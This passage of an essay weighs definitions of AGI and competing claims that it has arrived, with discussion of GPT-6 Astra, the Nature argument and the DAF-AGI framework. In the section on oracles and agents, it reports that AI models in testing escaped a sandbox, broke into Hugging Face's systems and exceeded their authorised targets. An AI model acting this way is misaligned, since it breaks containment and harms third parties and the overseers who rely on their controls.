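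Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, but said they had kept the steps general enough to cover alternative routes. They also said they had used conditional estimates, which assumed much faster construction of chip factories and a higher risk of war and regulation than they would otherwise expect. Some of these adjustments properly lower the total. But treating the last five conditions as separate requirements is questionable, since a war or a depression in the 2030s might delay AGI by a few years without delaying it past 2043. Their figure is too low for the intellectual part of the target, given what models have done since. It is still a useful reminder of how many other things have to go well for machines to do nearly all physical work too.

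### The argument that no threshold matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that forecasting a date for AGI is a mistake under any definition. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an unmistakable event with immediate strategic consequences. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would not know what to do differently. The economic effects would depend on how quickly organisations changed their work to use it, which has taken decades with earlier inventions. A definition based on abilities therefore can't be used to predict when the effects will come, and one based on effects can only be applied in hindsight.

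In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

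The record of recent forecasts supports them on one important point. Abilities improved faster than nearly everyone expected, but as most forecasters had predicted, there were no large effects on output and employment. If reaching a level of ability changed the economy by itself, forecasters who underestimated the abilities should have underestimated the economic effects too.

Forecasters reply that AI research is a special case because its product is better AI. A company can use a SAR to build the next system without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Mowshowitz grants that self-improvement has no single starting moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun, with people less and less involved. Cotra's adequacy threshold is also less arbitrary than most, since it marks the first time an industry could continue at all without people. She concedes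 that nobody would notice it being reached, because no company would hand its research to AIs that were only just able to continue it.

A single date is a poor summary, as the critics say, but the forecasters are right that something important can happen inside one industry before it shows in economic statistics. METR avoids part of this dispute by estimating how much AI is speeding up research, which requires no agreed threshold. The two sides still disagree about how soon faster research would change anything outside the laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor would have the better argument if a company automated its research but its next models still took years to change how hospitals and factories work.

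### Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, has offered to bet on some of these questions. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. He proposed five tests: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI would have to pass three for Musk to win. Other people added to the stake until it reached $500,000, but Musk never accepted. In 2024 Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, and Musk did not accept that either.

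Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, did take a bet with Marcus, which covers ten tasks and runs until the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight of them, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even.

Some of the tasks require only an ordinary person's abilities, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others require a professional's skills, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Three are beyond nearly everyone: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. The list therefore describes the combined abilities of several experts, plus some everyday skills.

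Converting proofs into a form a computer can check looked hard when the two men agreed on the terms, but teams of AI agents have since done it for some of the longest proofs in mathematics. AI is still weak at literary writing. Brundage can win even if AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, but only if it succeeds at all eight other tasks, including the Nobel-worthy discovery.

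## The claim that AI has already matched one human

Some researchers think AI has already matched one human. Musser recounts that in 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, made a more detailed argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026.

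### The argument in *Nature*

The argument has four premises.

1. Individual humans are the standard case of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it. No exact line separates the two, but people can recognise clear cases without one.
2. People credit each other with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
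3. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking or superhuman ability.
4. Current language models supply the evidence.

In Johnson's article for the university, Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too".

The fourth premise relies on three tiers of evidence.

| Tier | What it takes | Met by February 2026, according to the authors |
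|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required |

An experiment from March 2025 supports the claim for the lowest tier. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

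Critics of the first premise include Yann LeCun, who denies that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues call that view coherent but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. His objection does little to weaken their argument, because their conclusion is conditional. If he is right, people and machines could still share whatever people have instead.

The conclusion is weaker than the individual target, because a language model could have general intelligence without matching any one human. A surgeon and a number theorist both have general intelligence, though neither can do everything the other can. But the commentary starts from a stronger working definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This is close to the individual target, except that it requires only "almost all" of the tasks and does not specify which human.

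### Human tasks without a human body

Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, objected that the authors define AGI by what humans can do but leave out controlling a body, which takes a lot of brainpower. The authors call it an "anthropocentric bias" to demand this of a machine. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. Another reader, Will Conner, replied that the alien may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, and that Hawking had a body and made his own decisions.

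Story is right that the definition and the reply are inconsistent. Limiting the definition to intellectual tasks could fix this, much as Turing separated intellectual from physical capacities. Hawking is a better example for the target of matching one human, because a machine would need hardly any physical skill to equal him. But it would still have to see, recognise friends and remember last year's conversations, as he could.

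Recent results strengthen part of the objection. Most of the leading models' errors on *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading images, so the models still lack some of a person's visual ability, even on tasks that require no movement.

### The same behaviour from a person and a machine

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the second premise, arguing that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but this does not show that pigeons reason flexibly. In a recent study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold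 judgement, while the models tended to stay confident, even when the uncertainty was stated in the text they were given.

Withholding judgement is also behaviour, so the news study doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong evidence. A test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have shown the difference.

A better reason to doubt the premise is that a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad is much stronger evidence of a student's other abilities than of a model's. A student who wins one can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph and remember what she did yesterday, because nearly everyone can, but a model can win one and fail at both. Asking for further evidence from the model therefore isn't prejudice. Tim Maudlin, who raised the look-up table in the same discussion, likewise thinks that knowing how a system was made should affect what people infer from its behaviour.

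Chen and colleagues answer that no single test is decisive, that evidence accumulates, and that models have already produced more evidence than anyone demands of a person. But more evidence from exams and conversation does little to settle doubts about models' vision or memory.

They also reply to the complaint that models *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as fact. They say that people have false memories too and often assert them confidently. A reader at Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge is weak, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This objection is weaker now but still stands. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that cannot answer correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this rate fell from 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per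 cent for GPT-6 Astra. In November Artificial Analysis measured 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Benchmarks, reliability and a shop in San Francisco

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also dispute the evidence for the fourth premise. They say AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on fixed tests don't show such competence. For example, some chatbots have passed versions of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. In one medical study, models kept answering accurately when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions, which suggests they were relying on something other than the medical content.

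Their reply, written early in 2026, lists several weaknesses of the models of the time. Some of these criticisms have aged badly.

- They said that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. METR's 50 per cent time horizon for the best model has since risen from 12 hours to about a work week.
- They dismissed AI's solutions to some open mathematical problems as mostly rapid searches through existing techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. Neither point is a convincing account of the Riemann proof.
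- They said that models generalise poorly to new situations. On ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, Astra needed 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level, on average, than the people who solved them.

Their doubts about reliability have held up better. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's later estimate of a work week is based on newer tasks, so it is not directly comparable with Huxiu's figures. Huxiu also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop proves little about AI in general, but running it required everyday judgement that exams don't test.

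Some of Astra's reported scores changed. OpenAI's draft announcement listed 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and the final version listed 99.9. After the launch, the company also revised the hallucination rate it published for Astra from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then changed it back. Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor, 61, and found that it had fallen in the ranking on workplace tasks. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attributed the changing figures to developers rerunning tests with small adjustments until they get the best result.

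The critics' economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but slow adoption could keep that figure low even if the models were very capable.

Another objection to the Nature argument is that children learn from far fewer examples than models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one year. That is true of chess, but a slow learner may never catch up in work that keeps changing. Astra learns quickly within a session, and Huxiu says it invented its own notation for unfamiliar environments. But Astra discarded the notation afterwards and could not build on it in later tasks.

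### Oracles and agents

Conner's main objection was about agency. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when circumstances change and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't set their own goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare such a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. In their view, autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. Conner thought they were merely asserting what they needed to prove.

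The models' behaviour has since made the comparison with an oracle less apt. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. A system that finds forbidden ways to complete a task sets its own intermediate goals, even though someone else supplied the task.

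This answers part of Conner's objection. People still choose most of the tasks that AI systems do, and the ability to choose tasks matters more for matching a person than for being intelligent. A system that only answered questions, but answered them perfectly, could be brilliant. It would still not match a shopkeeper, who has to notice that the rent is due without being asked.

### What Brockman and Huang said

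A reply on a philosophy blog, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticizes Chen and colleagues for shifting from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The change matters because companies have attached their own meanings to AGI. Chen and colleagues agree that commercial standards distort the question, since they often require perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody expects of an individual person.

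Seven months after the commentary, two technology executives said that AGI had arrived. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's creation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as adding: "For me personally, I do think we're there".

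He was less definite about which model had crossed the threshold. In an interview before the launch, he said most people would place it at the previous model, Astra or the next one (summarised by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (Business Standard) notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*).

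Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter. That weekend he posted that Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, that "AGI has arrived" and that 400,000 more chips were coming online. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that he had declared AGI's arrival before, had recently said the term hardly mattered, and runs the company that sells the chips. These facts don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to ask what he was measuring.

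AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, found that neither man had given a definition, test or threshold of evidence. It therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Turing's game, Steve Wozniak's test of whether a robot can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, Nils Nilsson's test of whether machines can do ordinary human jobs, and the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

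Astra had no direct result on many of these tests. The evidence on Turing's game, for example, came from earlier GPT models. A more capable internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra helped check the solution. Together, these achievements describe OpenAI's research programme rather than any one system. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the Society's conclusion that the published evidence did not yet show that Astra was AGI. The Society distinguished tests that Astra had failed from tests that nobody had given it.

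By contrast, Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the research firm Forrester, classified Astra as an early form of competent AGI because of how it learns, collaborates and builds tools. But they also said its learning lasted only for a session, its collaboration was unreliable and it needed close supervision.

### One system under six definitions

The verdicts below are all about GPT-6 Astra, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model but has the widest range of published comparisons. They are based on different definitions.

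| Standard | Has Astra met it? | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: general intelligence, judged by behaviour | Yes | They held that earlier models already had |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows |
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI": the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Not settled | No comparison with skilled adults across enough tasks |
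| *A Definition of AGI*: a well-educated adult in all ten domains | Probably not | Its learning does not carry over between sessions |
| Chollet: learning new skills as efficiently as people | Partly | Fewer actions than the median human on 96% of game levels, after vastly more training |
| The individual target, for an ordinary sighted adult | No | Unreliable at counting objects in pictures, and little lasting memory |

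Newer models would change some scores but probably few verdicts. The charter is the hardest to apply, because a score of 41.4 per cent on an automation test is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score, and a large share of valuable work is physical. The "no" for the individual target is firmer because one clear gap is enough to rule out a match, provided the person chosen does not share it.

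The "yes" and the "no" are consistent. Chen and colleagues ask whether a system belongs in the same broad category as people, and a system can belong there despite serious gaps. Because their title calls this "human-level intelligence", readers can easily take them to claim that AI has matched one human, and their evidence does not suffice for that claim.

### Who writes the definition and who certifies it

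Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that new test results alone cannot settle such disputes, because the definitions measure different things. The paper proposes a framework called DAF-AGI for judging how well each definition could serve as a public standard. It grades them high, partial or low on five questions:

- *Test*: could competent evaluators agree on whether a system has passed?
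- *Breadth*: does the definition require a wide range of abilities, fixed in advance?
- *Autonomy*: does it state whether the system must set its own goals?
- *Comparison*: does it specify which humans, or what other standard, the system must match?
- *Stability*: will the same rule mean the same thing in later years?

Aguilera Briones graded five definitions of AGI, each of a different type, then applied them to a typical claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

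| What the definition measures | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Had AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacing paid workers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined |
| Levels of ability (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
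| A full profile of mental abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

The only type of claim that could support a yes received the lowest grades, largely because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks after seeing what the system does well. The typical claim also gains credibility from its reference to a well-educated adult, although the tests cover only some of what such an adult can do. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle whether the claim is true until its supporters specify the tasks, the people and the rule for passing.

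The same questions show where the Nature definition is weak. It clearly does not require autonomy, but "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" does not specify the tasks, how many count as almost all, or which human.

One person chose the definitions, wrote the questions and assigned the grades, and nobody has tested whether other graders would agree. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The learning-efficiency verdict relied on a best competition score of 24 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025, but ARC Prize reported 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The main point still holds, because better scores don't determine which definition to use. Huxiu argues that AGI cannot have arrived because people would then have stopped disagreeing about it, but people who measure different things can keep disagreeing whatever the machines do.

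DAF-AGI separately records who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not grade these answers, because having an interest in a verdict does not make it false. The same caution applies to sceptics such as Marcus, who has a reputation and a bet that depend on AI's failures, as well as to Huang, who sells chips.

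OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows how much can depend on certification. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly made the initial decision on whether it had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, and that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. An easier definition would therefore have ended those rights sooner. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again, making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and no longer tying the remaining payments to technological milestones.

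In September, a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI. He replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept, connected with the company's mission.
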